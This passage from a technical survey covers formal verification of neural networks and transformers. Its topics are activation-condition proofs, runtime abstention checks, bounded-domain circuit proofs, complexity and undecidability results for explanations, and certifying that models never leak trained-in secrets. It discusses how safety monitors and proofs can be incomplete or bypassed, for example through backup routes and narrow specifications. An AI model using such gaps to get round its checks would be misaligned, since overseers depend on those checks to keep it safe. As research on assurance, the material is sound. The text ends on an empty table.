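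Research on network compression uses the same kind of transfer. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression*, merge a large network and a small one into a single network whose output is the difference between theirs. They bound this difference over the domain, then use the small network to speed up safety checks on the large one. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) presents a way to reduce networks with a proved bound on how far the reduced network deviates from the original, and suggests that the reduced network might also be easier to explain.

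### Why not verify the property directly?

The main objection is that proving a circuit faithful already requires reasoning about the whole network. Hadad and colleagues check faithfulness by joining a copy of the circuit to the full network, feeding both the same input and having the verifier bound the difference between their outputs. A verifier that can analyse the network plus the copy could presumably have analysed the network alone and proved that the forbidden token never ranks first, while one that can't analyse the network can't prove the circuit faithful either. Xiang and Shao's merged network also contains the large one, so the time spent computing the bound must be subtracted from the time saved later.

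The objection is strong but not decisive, because a larger problem is not always harder. Suppose the network computes g(x) + s(x), where g is complicated and s is small and simple, and the circuit computes only g(x). Their outputs differ by s(x), so a verifier that detects the shared part has to bound only s. It then proves the safety margin on g alone. Real networks rarely separate this way, because the components outside a circuit usually feed into it.

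Activation conditions offer a more practical way to divide the work. To prove that every input in a region A gets an output with property B, Gopinath and colleagues choose a pattern σ at a hidden layer, then prove that every input in A produces σ and that σ guarantees B. The first proof involves only the layers up to σ, and the second can treat the hidden layer as its input and analyse only the layers after it. Together they still cover the whole network, but splitting can greatly reduce the number of cases to check. In the worst case, each ReLU that could be on or off doubles that number, so a single proof with 40 of them has about a trillion cases, while two separate proofs with 20 each have about two million in total.

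If the property is true, a suitable σ always exists. Let R be the set of hidden states that inputs in A can reach, and let S be the set of hidden states from which B follows. If B holds throughout A, then R lies inside S, and any condition that contains R and stays within S is a suitable σ. However, there may not be one simple enough to find and check.

Gopinath and colleagues tested the method on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and recommends whether to turn. One property took 31 minutes to prove directly and seven minutes with the proof split at the fifth layer. For another, the direct proof timed out after 12 hours. The pattern they had found covered only part of that property's region, so they proved that part in about an hour and divided the rest into parallel checks, the longest taking 2 hours and 10 minutes.

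These savings are real, although reporting the longest of many parallel checks hides the total computation. The seven-minute proof also needed a pattern that fixed the on/off status of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Such a detailed pattern helps a verifier but explains little to a person. Work on small transformers gives some evidence that understanding a mechanism can also shorten proofs, but the ACAS Xu result does not depend on anyone understanding the pattern.

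A second reply is that one proof can serve many claims. Once a verifier has proved that σ guarantees B, it only has to prove that each new input region leads to σ. Likewise, a circuit whose logits are all within δ of the network's can support claims about many forbidden tokens. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) applies this idea with "templates", which are regions of hidden states that a verifier has already proved safe. For each new query, the verifier follows the possible inputs to the template's layer, and the proof is finished if all the resulting states fall inside the template.

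Reuse saves time only if the templates match often enough. Suppose the later layers take 60 seconds to analyse, checking a template takes one second, half of the queries match, and creating the templates takes 300 seconds. Each query then saves 29 seconds on average, so it takes 11 queries to recover the time spent creating the templates. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) presents a performance model that predicts when reuse is worthwhile. In practice, its templates are boxes, which give each neuron a minimum and a maximum value, because a verifier can compare boxes very quickly.

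A proof also can't be reused after the weights change, because it applies only to one particular network. A developer who updates a model every few weeks may not have time to reuse a proof enough to justify the work of producing it. Boxes, like the 48-neuron pattern, are useful without being understandable. Both replies are good arguments for breaking a proof into steps at a hidden layer, but weaker arguments for making those steps explanations a person can follow.

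### Checking the condition while the model runs

Developers can avoid the coverage proof if the system checks σ each time it runs. They prove once that σ guarantees P. During use, the system computes the activations up to σ's layer and continues only if σ holds. Otherwise it abstains, for example by declining to answer or passing the request to a person. Inputs that don't satisfy σ make the system less useful rather than less safe.

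With all three harmlessness conditions, the four-feature model would answer on the seven harmless patterns and abstain on the nine harmful ones. If the developer had found only {b=0, h=0}, it would answer on four patterns and abstain on 12, three of them harmless. An attacker who knew the condition could make the system abstain but could not produce an answer that violates P. A monitor that has only passed sampled tests does not guarantee this.

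Gopinath and colleagues proposed a similar check to save time. When a pattern that determines the class holds at a hidden layer, their system returns the class immediately; otherwise it runs the rest of the network. They note that this cannot reduce accuracy if a verifier has proved the patterns. Their test on handwritten digits used patterns that had only passed checks on data, and one setting saved 22% of the running time while accuracy fell from 99.43% to 99.03%. Running the rest of the network is fine when the goal is speed, but a safety system has to abstain when no pattern holds, because the full network has no guarantee on those inputs.

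For generated text, the check has to succeed at every token. If the condition holds for 99.9% of tokens and failures are independent, a 500-token answer finishes without interruption only 61% of the time. The condition must also cover earlier positions, because attention heads in later layers copy information from them.

A simpler alternative to this scheme is to let the model finish and test P on the output before releasing it. If P is "the answer contains no forbidden phrase", a text search can check it without any proof about activations. A proved activation condition is useful when testing the finished output is not enough. For example, P may also concern nearby inputs, as in "no small change to this prompt would produce a different decision", or the system may have to act before the whole output is available.

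### Somani's case for bounded domains

One can also choose a domain small enough to make a complete proof feasible. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), the independent researcher Neel Somani proposes picking a narrow task, declaring a finite set of prompts and the tokens to compare, and proving exact claims about a circuit on that set. Somani does not try to verify a language model end to end.

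The main task, for a model the size of GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019), is to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. Somani first searched the trained model for circuits and tested them on new prompts. On the similar task of matching brackets, one circuit was right on all the prompts used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A circuit found with more data got 255 of 256. The bracket circuit that finally passed a test of 512 new prompts contained all 144 of the model's attention heads, so the search had excluded little of the model.

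To build a circuit that a solver could check, Somani therefore removed the model's normalisation layers, replaced the attention pattern of selected heads with short programs that use token identities and positions, and trained only the weights that carry information through those heads. The final quotation circuit has three connections: from the embeddings to the first MLP, from there to one of the program-controlled heads, and from that head to the logits. The proofs show that the circuit favours the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in the declared set, even if every number in its final hidden state changes by up to 0.01. They also show that each connection is necessary to the circuit on 640 of the prompts. The full set of proofs took 67 seconds.

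The model had a real backup route like the one through h. Before installing the programs, Somani switched off the two attention heads that the search had selected, and the full model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. If the behaviour had been harmful, disabling those heads would have left it in place on 98% of the prompts. The final model still had the backup route. The proof that every connection is necessary is correct, but it applies only within the circuit, which does not include the backup route.

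Somani states that the proofs do not apply to the original, unmodified model or to prompts outside the declared set, and the solver found a counterexample on one short synthetic input outside that set. Somani also concedes that one could compare the model's choices on the 1,280 listed prompts by running it on each of them. This is the direct-verification objection again, and it is largely right for a finite list of prompts.

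The proofs mainly add the guarantee about changes to the hidden state, because it covers infinitely many states, which could not all be listed. This guarantee could also help link the circuit to the full model. Somani certifies that changes of up to about 0.015 per number are harmless on every prompt studied. If the rest of the network never shifted the final hidden state by more than that, the circuit's choice would carry over to the full model. The paper does not prove such a bound, and it measures the full model's choices only by running the model.

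Bounded domains suit systems whose inputs the developer controls, such as a tool that fills in fixed templates. They are much less suited to a public chatbot, where users can type anything.

### The limit set by the specification

Verification work uses "safe" in a narrow sense. Xiang and Shao define a network as safe if and only if none of its reachable outputs violates the specification P. A network can therefore meet this definition and still cause a kind of harm that P leaves out.

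P can be narrow. Somani's quotation proof establishes only that the correct quotation mark outranks the incorrect one, so some third token could outrank both. A safety property about one forbidden token has a similar gap, because the model might spell the same word with several smaller tokens, translate it or describe it.

Defining harm in terms of internal features is even riskier. In the four-feature example, harm depends on b by stipulation. In a real model, "the topic is dangerous" would be a label that researchers gave to a feature after looking at examples, and the feature might stay off when a user describes the same topic in euphemisms. A verifier can find such a prompt and return it as a counterexample to {b=0, h=0} if P describes the output itself. But if the developer has defined harm through the features, the harmful answer counts as safe and the proof succeeds.

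The domain and the mathematical model of the network are also part of the specification. A proof about typed prompts does not cover text the system retrieves from a website unless D includes it. Somani's proofs use exact fractions, whereas real hardware rounds. The two sets of logits differed by at most about one part in a hundred million in that case, but rounding alone could invalidate a proof with a very thin margin.

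## Theorems on how hard exact explanations are to find and check

After a developer chooses a specification and a domain, a program must carry out the proof. Complexity theory describes how the work grows with the problem's size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of that size, such as n² or n³, and theorists treat a problem as tractable if such an algorithm exists. Trying every combination of n on/off features takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10⁹⁰ steps for 300 features.

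### Three classes of question

The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. Three larger classes matter here, and each contains a natural question about a network f and an input x:

- **NP:** "Can changing at most k features of x change the output?" A "yes" has a short proof, namely the changed input, because anyone can run the network on it. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time.
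- **coNP:** "Does fixing the features in S guarantee the output?" Here a "no" has a short proof, which is a counterexample. A "yes" is a claim about every way of filling in the other features, and it may have no short proof.
- **Σ₂P** (read "sigma-two-P"): "Does any set of at most k features guarantee the output?" This question has the form "there exists a set such that, for all values of the other features, the output stays the same". Even someone who already has the right set must still answer a coNP question to confirm it.

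A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Complete problems are therefore the hardest in their class. Nearly all theorists assume that NP-complete problems need more than polynomial time, that NP and coNP differ, and that Σ₂P is larger than both, but nobody has proved any of these assumptions.

### Checking a reason, shrinking it and finding the smallest

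Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, determined the complexity of these questions for ReLU networks with on/off inputs. Finding a small change that alters the output is NP-complete, checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, and finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂P-complete.

Checking a sufficient reason is hard because ReLU neurons can compute logical operations. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(1 − a) computes NOT a, and ReLU(a + b − 1) computes a AND b. By combining such neurons, one can turn any Boolean formula into a network of similar size that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. For an input on which the formula is false, the empty set is a sufficient reason for the output 0 exactly when the formula is false on every input. A fast checker could therefore quickly determine whether any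 given formula can be true, which is the NP-complete satisfiability problem (SAT).

If an output of 1 stands for harm, the same construction shows that it is coNP-hard to check even the simplest safety claim, that the network is never harmful. This holds even when no explanation is involved.

Barceló and colleagues did not analyse subset-minimal reasons, but the deletion procedure finds one for n features with n checks, so the task takes at most n times as much computation as checking. It also cannot be much easier than checking. In the network built from a formula, a subset-minimal reason for the output 0 is empty exactly when the formula is never true, so a fast way to find one would also solve SAT quickly.

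Finding the smallest reason also requires choosing among sets of features. With 100 features, the deletion procedure needs 100 checks, but there are about 5 × 10²⁰ sets of 20 features that might be sufficient. The hitting-set method avoids trying them all, but it can still take exponentially many rounds, and each round includes a coNP check.

Barceló and colleagues compared networks with two simpler kinds of model: decision trees (along with a slightly more general kind of diagram) and perceptrons, which have no hidden layer and only compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The row on subset-minimal reasons follows from the deletion argument above.

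| Task | Decision trees | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a small change that alters the output | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find a subset-minimal reason | polynomial | polynomial | at most n coNP checks |
| Find the smallest reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂P-complete |

For a perceptron, one can rank the features by how strongly they push towards the current output and test whether the top k are enough to guarantee it. For a decision tree, it is easy to check whether a given set of features is sufficient but hard to find a sufficient set of k features. Both tasks are hard for a neural network, but proving that a given set is sufficient requires only the check.

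### When some part of the problem is small

A problem that is hard in general can still be manageable when some quantity stays small. It is fixed-parameter tractable if the exponential part of its running time depends only on that quantity. Barceló and colleagues illustrate this with two NP-complete problems about graphs. A vertex cover is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge. Searching for one with k nodes takes about 2ᵏ times as many steps as the size of the graph, a factor of only about 1,000 when k = 10. A clique is a set of nodes that all connect to each other. Nobody knows a comparable algorithm for finding cliques, and a graph of 1,000 nodes has about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of 10 nodes to try. Problems are called W[1]-hard if they are at least as hard as finding cliques when difficulty is measured in terms of such a quantity.

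Shallow networks are hard to explain too, since the hardness results of Barceló and colleagues hold even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. Adolfi and colleagues tightened this for sufficient reasons over input features, showing that finding a small one is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. Depth can still add difficulty. For the question about small changes, and with limits on the size of the weights, Barceló and colleagues show that 36-layer networks are strictly harder than 6-layer ones, assuming that a further hierarchy of complexity classes does not collapse.

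### Domains where only one smallest set exists

In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studies global sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that determine a system's output on every input. If the domain contains every combination of feature values, there is exactly one smallest such set. It consists of every feature that can change the output for at least one setting of the others.

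The proof combines two inputs into a third. Suppose the sets I and J each determine the output, and the inputs x and y agree on the features that I and J share. Let z take x's values on I and y's values everywhere else. Since z agrees with x on I, it gets the same output as x. It also agrees with y on J, so it gets the same output as y. Therefore x and y get the same output, and the shared features alone determine it. Repeating this leaves one smallest set.

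There is then no choice to make, but checking is still necessary. Simas proves that determining whether even one feature can be removed is coNP-complete when a compact circuit defines the system.

If some combinations of feature values are impossible, splicing two inputs can produce one outside the domain, and there can again be more than one minimal sufficient set. For example, if the domain contains only (0,0) and (1,1), and they have different outputs, either feature alone determines the output. When a circuit defines which combinations are possible, deciding whether a sufficient set exists within a size limit is Σ₂P-complete. Hidden activations are restricted in this way, since many combinations of them are unreachable.

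Simas also gives an example of how much a claim about all possible inputs can differ from one about tested inputs. A digit classifier reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 distinct held-out inputs, 11 of the blocks are enough to determine every prediction. Over all 4¹⁶ combinations, about 4.3 billion, 15 are necessary, and a pair of inputs for each of the four extra blocks shows that it is needed. Simas could check this without running the classifier billions of times because the classifier's decision-tree structure divides the inputs into boxes with one prediction each, and comparing pairs of boxes is enough. A general neural network doesn't provide such a short list of boxes.

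### Circuits in multi-layer perceptrons

For circuits, the difficulty depends on whether the claim concerns one input or all of them. On a single input, a circuit is easy to check by running it and the network and comparing their outputs, but it is hard to find. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a circuit of at most k neurons that reproduces a multi-layer perceptron's output on one input is NP-complete.

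The proof turns a graph into a four-layer network with one input neuron, one neuron for each node, one for each edge, and one output neuron. An edge neuron is active only if the neurons for both of its ends are present. Finding a triangle in the graph then amounts to finding a circuit of eight neurons when the output neuron produces 1 only if at least three edge neurons are active. The input and output neurons take up two of the eight, so the other six must include three edge neurons and the neurons for all the nodes those edges touch. This is possible only if the three edges touch just three nodes, which makes them a triangle.

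In a graph with nodes A, B, C and D and edges AB, BC, CA and CD, the neurons for A, B, C, AB, BC and CA form a circuit of eight together with the input and output neurons. If the edges instead form a square (AB, BC, CD and DA), any three of them touch all four nodes, so the smallest circuit has nine neurons. The same construction works for larger cliques, so a fast way to find small circuits would also find cliques.

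The constructed network is four layers deep regardless of the graph's size, with one input, one output and weights of 0 or 1. The problem is therefore W[1]-hard even when the depth, the weights and the size of the requested circuit are all small.

For a circuit that must match the network on every input, the search becomes Σ₂P-complete, because the question is whether there exists a circuit such that, for all inputs, the outputs agree. Checking a given circuit is then a coNP question, since one input on which the outputs differ refutes it. Adolfi and colleagues obtained related results for other questions about circuits:

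| Question | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Do at most k neurons reproduce the output alone? | NP-complete | Σ₂P-complete |
| Does removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, at most Σ₂P |
| Does patching at most k neurons produce a target output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, at most Σ₂P |
| Do at most k neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, at most Σ₂P | NP-hard, at most Σ₂P |
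| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

The last two rows are the most relevant to backup routes, like the one in Somani's model. Adolfi and colleagues call a set of neurons necessary if it overlaps every circuit that is sufficient for the behaviour. Removing such a set breaks every route, as a developer must do to disable a harmful behaviour. Finding a small necessary set is hard even for a single input.

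The question about surviving removals is easier to answer when the given set is small. A set of 20 suspect neurons has about a million subsets, and a computer can try removing each one on a single input. For a claim about all inputs, the number of input neurons must also be small.

A few questions are tractable. Given two collections of inputs, one can quickly find every neuron that is active above a threshold on every input in the first and below it on every input in the second. Adolfi and colleagues also define a weaker, "quasi-minimal" circuit that an algorithm can find in polynomial time. They leave open the complexity of finding subset-minimal circuits of any size. The deletion procedure does not settle this question, because sufficiency is not always monotone for circuits.

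These theorems concern multi-layer perceptrons. Transformers contain perceptron blocks, so Adolfi and colleagues expect the results to be relevant to any search for neuron-level circuits in language models. Attention raises further problems, partly because a transformer's input has no fixed length.

### Transformers that read text of any length

A perceptron with n on/off features has 2ⁿ possible inputs, so a program can eventually answer any question about it. A transformer that accepts text of any length has infinitely many possible inputs, and some questions about it may be undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers them correctly in every case, however long it runs.

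*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a given transformer encoder outputs 1 for at least one text. An encoder reads a text and classifies it without generating more. If 1 means "harmful", a safety proof must show that no such text exists. Checking a sufficient reason is a special case of this problem. In the paper's example, the claim is that a spam filter rejects every message containing a given set of suspicious words, and the claim is false if the filter accepts even one such message.

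The answer depends on how the attention heads assign weight. In an ordinary transformer, each head uses the softmax function, which gives some weight to every token it can see. Theorists often study a simplification called hardmax, which divides all the weight equally among the tokens with the highest score. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that the question is undecidable for hardmax encoders that have sufficiently detailed information about each token's position.

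The proof relies on the problem of deciding whether tiles of given types can be arranged, from a given first tile to a given last one, so that they obey rules about which tiles may be neighbours. No algorithm can solve every case of this problem if the arrangement can be any size. For each set of rules, one can build an encoder that reads a text as a list of tiles, row by row, and accepts it only if every rule holds. An algorithm that could tell whether such an encoder accepts at least one text would therefore solve the tiling problem.

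That paper left the softmax case open. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) then proved undecidability for softmax transformers with only two attention layers and no information about word order. Their encoder counts tokens and accepts a text if the counts solve a given polynomial equation. No algorithm can determine, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, which is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem.

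The encoder multiplies counts by averaging. For example, the text "a a b" with an end marker has four positions. Averaging over them gives 2/4, the share of positions that hold an a. The encoder then keeps the value 1/2 at the position of b, writes 0 at the others and averages again. The result is 1/8, which equals (2 × 1)/4², the product of the two counts divided by a known number. Longer texts produce finer fractions, so the encoder needs more digits of precision for them.

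Models that generate text have another source of undecidability. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) shows that softmax transformers can carry out any computation if they may write unlimited intermediate steps (a chain of thought). Deciding whether such a model ever produces a particular token is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program.

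### What fixed precision and a limited context change

Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits and read a limited number of tokens. Either restriction makes the question decidable.

An encoder with fixed precision can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so if it accepts an extremely long text, one can cut stretches from that text without changing the result. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange use this to show that if an encoder with fixed precision and repeating position codes accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, whether it uses softmax or hardmax. Deciding whether such an encoder accepts any text is therefore in NEXPTIME, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a program can check in exponential time. With arbitrary position codes, the question is at least as hard as everything in NEXPTIME, so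 no polynomial-time algorithm can answer it. This conclusion needs no unproved assumption, but the hardness proof uses hardmax.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, prove an even higher complexity for unique-hard-attention transformers. Each head in these transformers copies information only from the highest-scoring position, and a fixed rule picks the leftmost or rightmost position in a tie. Word order information comes only from masking, which can restrict a head to earlier or later positions. Determining whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case an algorithm needs memory exponential in the transformer's size. The result also holds with fixed precision.

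The problem is hard because a small transformer can check a long count. For example, a small transformer of this kind can accept only texts that list the binary numbers in order from 0000 to 1111, each followed by a symbol, by comparing each number with the one before. It handles only four bits at a time, but the shortest text it accepts contains 16 numbers. By stacking such lists into rows, Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with n, while the shortest text they accept has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens. For n = 8, that is about 10⁷⁷ tokens. No computer could store a text that long, so a tester could never observe the transformer accepting one.

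Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete. Checking whether a circuit matches a whole model on every possible text is a special case of this problem. Small design changes can lower the complexity. If every head looks only at earlier positions and breaks ties by taking the leftmost, deciding whether the transformer accepts any text at all drops to NEXPTIME. Unique hard attention can express everything that fixed-precision softmax can, and possibly more, so the EXPSPACE result does not automatically apply to softmax models.

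A limited context has a larger effect than fixed precision. If the text can have at most n tokens, a text that the encoder accepts is itself a short proof, because anyone can run the encoder on it. The question is then in NP, and it is NP-complete for classes that include the hardmax encoders above. (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange also give a NEXPTIME-complete version, in which the limit n appears in binary. The work for a given n is the same, but theorists measure it against the number of digits in n.)

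| Attention | Text length | Precision | Does the model accept any text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax, detailed positions | unlimited | grows with length | undecidable |
| Softmax, two layers, no positions | unlimited | grows with length | undecidable |
| Unique hard attention, masking | unlimited | fixed | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Softmax or hardmax, repeating positions | unlimited | fixed | in NEXPTIME |
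| Hardmax, detailed positions | at most n tokens | any | NP-complete |

The last row is the relevant one for deployed models, because their limited context rules out texts of 10⁷⁷ tokens. For these models, proving that no harmful text exists is a coNP problem, as is checking a sufficient reason for an ordinary network. Undecidability and EXPSPACE-hardness are serious obstacles to claims about all texts of any length.

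### Certifying that a model never leaks a secret

The theoretical work closest to a safety assurance is Feng and Stiller's *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026). They ask whether any prompt in a fixed set makes the model leak protected information, given a limit on answer length, a rule for choosing tokens and a judge, which is a program that recognises answers containing that information.

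When the model chooses its tokens deterministically, finding a leaking prompt is NP-complete and certifying that none exists is coNP-complete. So unless NP equals coNP, no system of certificates can be sound, cover every safe model, and keep every certificate short and quick to check. For some safe models, a developer would therefore have no short proof to give a regulator who would rather check one than repeat the work.

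The same theorem applies to conditions on a model's activations. Suppose a developer offers a condition on the hidden layer, with short, checkable proofs that every prompt leads to activations that meet it and that any activations that meet it produce a harmless answer. The condition and its proofs would together be a short certificate of safety. So, unless NP equals coNP, some safe models have no condition with such proofs at any layer.

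Feng and Stiller also identify where in the attention mechanism the difficulty begins. Consider one attention layer with one head, and suppose the model picks the forbidden token whenever a certain difference between two logits is positive. Let bᵢ be the positive weight that the head gives to position i, vᵢ the amount that position contributes, and β a constant. The forbidden token wins if:

β + (Σ bᵢvᵢ)/(Σ bᵢ) > 0.

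Multiplying by Σ bᵢ, which is positive, gives an equivalent condition:

Σ bᵢ(vᵢ + β) > 0.

Each position now adds its own term. If users can choose the token at each position freely, and those choices do not affect the head's query, the worst prompt has the worst token at every position. With 100 positions and 50,000 tokens, finding it takes five million evaluations, even though there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible prompts.

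The method still works if earlier layers combine information from short windows of neighbouring tokens, but the computation required then grows roughly as the vocabulary size raised to the window length. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a three-token window has about 10¹⁴ possible contents.

With two heads, the sum contains two fractions with different denominators. Clearing the denominators multiplies the contributions of different positions together, so one can no longer choose each token separately. Certification becomes coNP-complete, though possibly only for cases where the two logits are almost exactly equal. Two single-head layers that attend to the whole text also make certification hard, even when the gap between the logits is reasonably large. The GPT-2-sized model that Somani studied has 144 heads, so ordinary language models are well outside the easy case.

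Random sampling can make exact certification even harder. Certification then means proving that, for every prompt, the probability of a leak is below some cutoff. If the only randomness is one final draw from a list of answers with known probabilities, one can read a prompt's leak probability off the list, and certification stays in coNP. In ordinary text generation, each sampled token affects the next ones, so finding the exact probability for even one prompt can require adding up exponentially many continuations, and certification moves to a class above coNP. Estimating the leak probability for one given prompt by sampling many answers is much easier, provided the true probability is not too close to the cutoff.

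Feng and Stiller also consider the problem of designing a defence, which means deciding whether some change to the model preserves a list of harmless answers and prevents every leak. This is Σ₂P-complete because it has the same form as the search for the smallest explanation, in that there must be a change that works for every prompt. If the developer has a short list of candidate changes, the problem drops to coNP because, as with explanations, the developer no longer has to search for a candidate but must still prove that it works.

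### Worst cases and trained networks

All of these results describe worst cases. A hardness theorem shows that no algorithm is fast on every network, including networks built to encode a clique problem or a tiling puzzle. Networks trained by gradient descent are not designed to encode such problems, and exact explanations for them could be easier to find and check.

SAT is NP-complete, yet solvers handle many large practical instances because those instances have structure that the solvers can use. Adolfi and colleagues point out that every NP-complete question about circuits on a single input translates efficiently into SAT, so researchers can use these solvers in place of less well understood search methods. The same solvers can answer coNP questions by showing that a formula has no solution. Σ₂P questions have no such direct translation, so answering them requires calling a solver repeatedly,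 as the hitting-set method does.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes them easier to explain, but they doubt that this is generally so, given the evidence so far. Existing methods for finding circuits often disagree with each other, return circuits that do not match the network, or work well on one task and badly on another. One popular method removes components one at a time when doing so barely changes the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so they infer that it is unlikely to solve the hard problem of finding minimal circuits. Redundancy could make a search easier because there would be more circuits to find, but each would be a competing explanation. Redundancy also makes safety harder to ensure because it adds routes to block.

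That evidence is mostly about finding small circuits, but a safety assurance only needs a true explanation. A proof about a circuit of 5,000 neurons is as valid as one about the smallest possible circuit of 500. The Σ₂P results, and the theorems showing that even near-smallest circuits are hard to find, therefore matter much less to people who only need a guarantee about a model than to people who want to understand it. If a developer stops the deletion procedure early or starts from a guess, the only drawback is that the circuit may be larger.

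The remaining obstacle is checking. Bergsträßer and colleagues report substantial progress over a decade on tools for checking feed-forward networks, with an annual competition to compare them, but describe transformers as "largely out of reach".

A developer can also choose a model that is easier to check. Simas recommends building systems in which the structure that proves a claim stays visible, as the boxes did for the digit classifier. Restricting attention to short windows is another example, although it would probably make a language model much less capable.

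For a small enough domain, complexity hardly matters, because one can run the model on every prompt. Feng and Stiller did this with made-up 16-character secrets they had trained into two open-weight models. They tested 48 pairs of a secret and a model version, running all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set one at a time for each pair, and found leaks in 30 pairs. On average, testing a random 256 of the prompts would have missed every leak in about 41% of those 30 pairs. Where only one prompt caused a leak, a tester would have needed to run 3,892 of the 4,096 for a 95% chance of finding it.

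The complete check also depended on how the prompts were batched. When Feng and Stiller ran the same prompts in batches of eight, one of the 48 verdicts changed, because the only leaking answer appeared in that run. A certificate from either run would have been valid only for the batching used in that run.

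## Theorems on approximate and probabilistic explanations

If exact explanations are too hard to compute, a developer might settle for approximate ones. An approximate explanation may be larger than necessary, but its guarantee still holds for every input in the domain. Alternatively, the guarantee may hold only with some probability, as with an activation condition that leads to a harmless answer 99.9% of the time.

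Extra size mainly makes an explanation longer, which is usually acceptable in a safety argument. For input features, it can also make the explanation apply to fewer inputs. With on/off features, a sufficient reason that fixes 30 values applies to about a thousandth as many inputs as one that fixes 20, so the developer needs more reasons to cover the domain. A circuit's claim covers the same domain whatever the circuit's size. A probability below 1 weakens the claim itself, because it allows exceptions without identifying them.

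### How close to the smallest size an algorithm can get

Adolfi and colleagues examine five possible guarantees for algorithms that search for the smallest sufficient circuit in a multi-layer perceptron. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can provide any of them, whether the circuit has to match the network on one input or on all of them. The first guarantee is that the circuit has at most a fixed number of extra neurons. The second is that the circuit is larger than the smallest one by at most any percentage the user chooses, such as 1%. The other three allow the algorithm to fail on a small number of inputs, give a wrong answer with low probability, or occasionally take a very long time. The same results hold for finding the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output.

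These results do not give a numerical factor, and ruling out "any percentage the user picks" does not by itself rule out a circuit at most twice the smallest size. For input features, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, prove explicit factors. They distinguish three kinds of sufficient reason by what happens to the features outside it. For a ReLU network with n features and any ε above 0, guaranteeing a reason within the following factor of the smallest is hard:

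| What the other features do | Factor | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Take any values within a set distance of the input | n^(1/2−ε) | Σ₂P-hard |
| Take random values | n^(1−ε) | NP-hard |
| Take one preset value each, such as a mask token | n^(1−ε) | NP-hard |

With 10,000 features and ε = 0.01, the factors are about 91 and 9,100. If the smallest reason in the first row had 20 features, an algorithm guaranteed to stay within a factor of 91 could still return about 1,800. The theorems concern how difficulty grows with n, so they establish nothing definite about 10,000 features, but these figures illustrate how weak a guarantee can be and still be out of reach for a fast algorithm. For the other two rows, a fast algorithm can hardly improve on returning all n features, which is never more than n times the size of the smallest non-empty reason.

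With preset values, a single run of the network is enough to check a candidate. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from the search.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur respond by training networks to output a small sufficient reason along with each prediction. Training penalises large sets of features and sets that fail to preserve the prediction when the other features change. It uses adversarial attacks to search for the most damaging change when a reason must hold under every nearby one. This method produces candidate reasons quickly but does not prove that they are sufficient, so a verifier would still have to check each one.

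### From quasi-minimal to smallest

For known inputs, an algorithm by Adolfi and colleagues finds a "quasi-minimal" circuit in polynomial time. Such a circuit is faithful and comes with one known "breaking point", a component whose removal makes the circuit unfaithful. This is a much weaker standard of minimality, because the rest of the circuit may contain any number of useless components.

The algorithm uses binary search. It puts the network's components in a list and considers the circuits that keep only the first i of them. The circuit that keeps every component is faithful, and the empty circuit is unfaithful unless the behaviour needs no components. So for some i, the first i components are faithful and the first i − 1 are not, which makes component i a breaking point. To find one, the algorithm tests the circuit at the middle of the list, continues in the lower half if that circuit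 is faithful and in the upper half if it isn't, and repeats. A network of 1,000 components needs about ten checks. The search works even if faithfulness changes several times along the list, because the remaining stretch always starts with an unfaithful circuit and ends with a faithful one.

When the circuit must match the network on every input, each check becomes a coNP problem. Adolfi and colleagues leave the complexity of this version open.

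Hadad and colleagues place quasi-minimality at the bottom of a ladder with four levels, which they illustrate with a small logical network. It uses XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network has two inputs and six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂

The output is the XOR of all six components. v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅ because their values are equal, and v₆ is always 0. This leaves v₁, which equals x₂, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its components equals x₂ on all four inputs. In the table, n is the number of components.

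| Level | Requirement | Example | Faithfulness checks |
|---|---|---|---|
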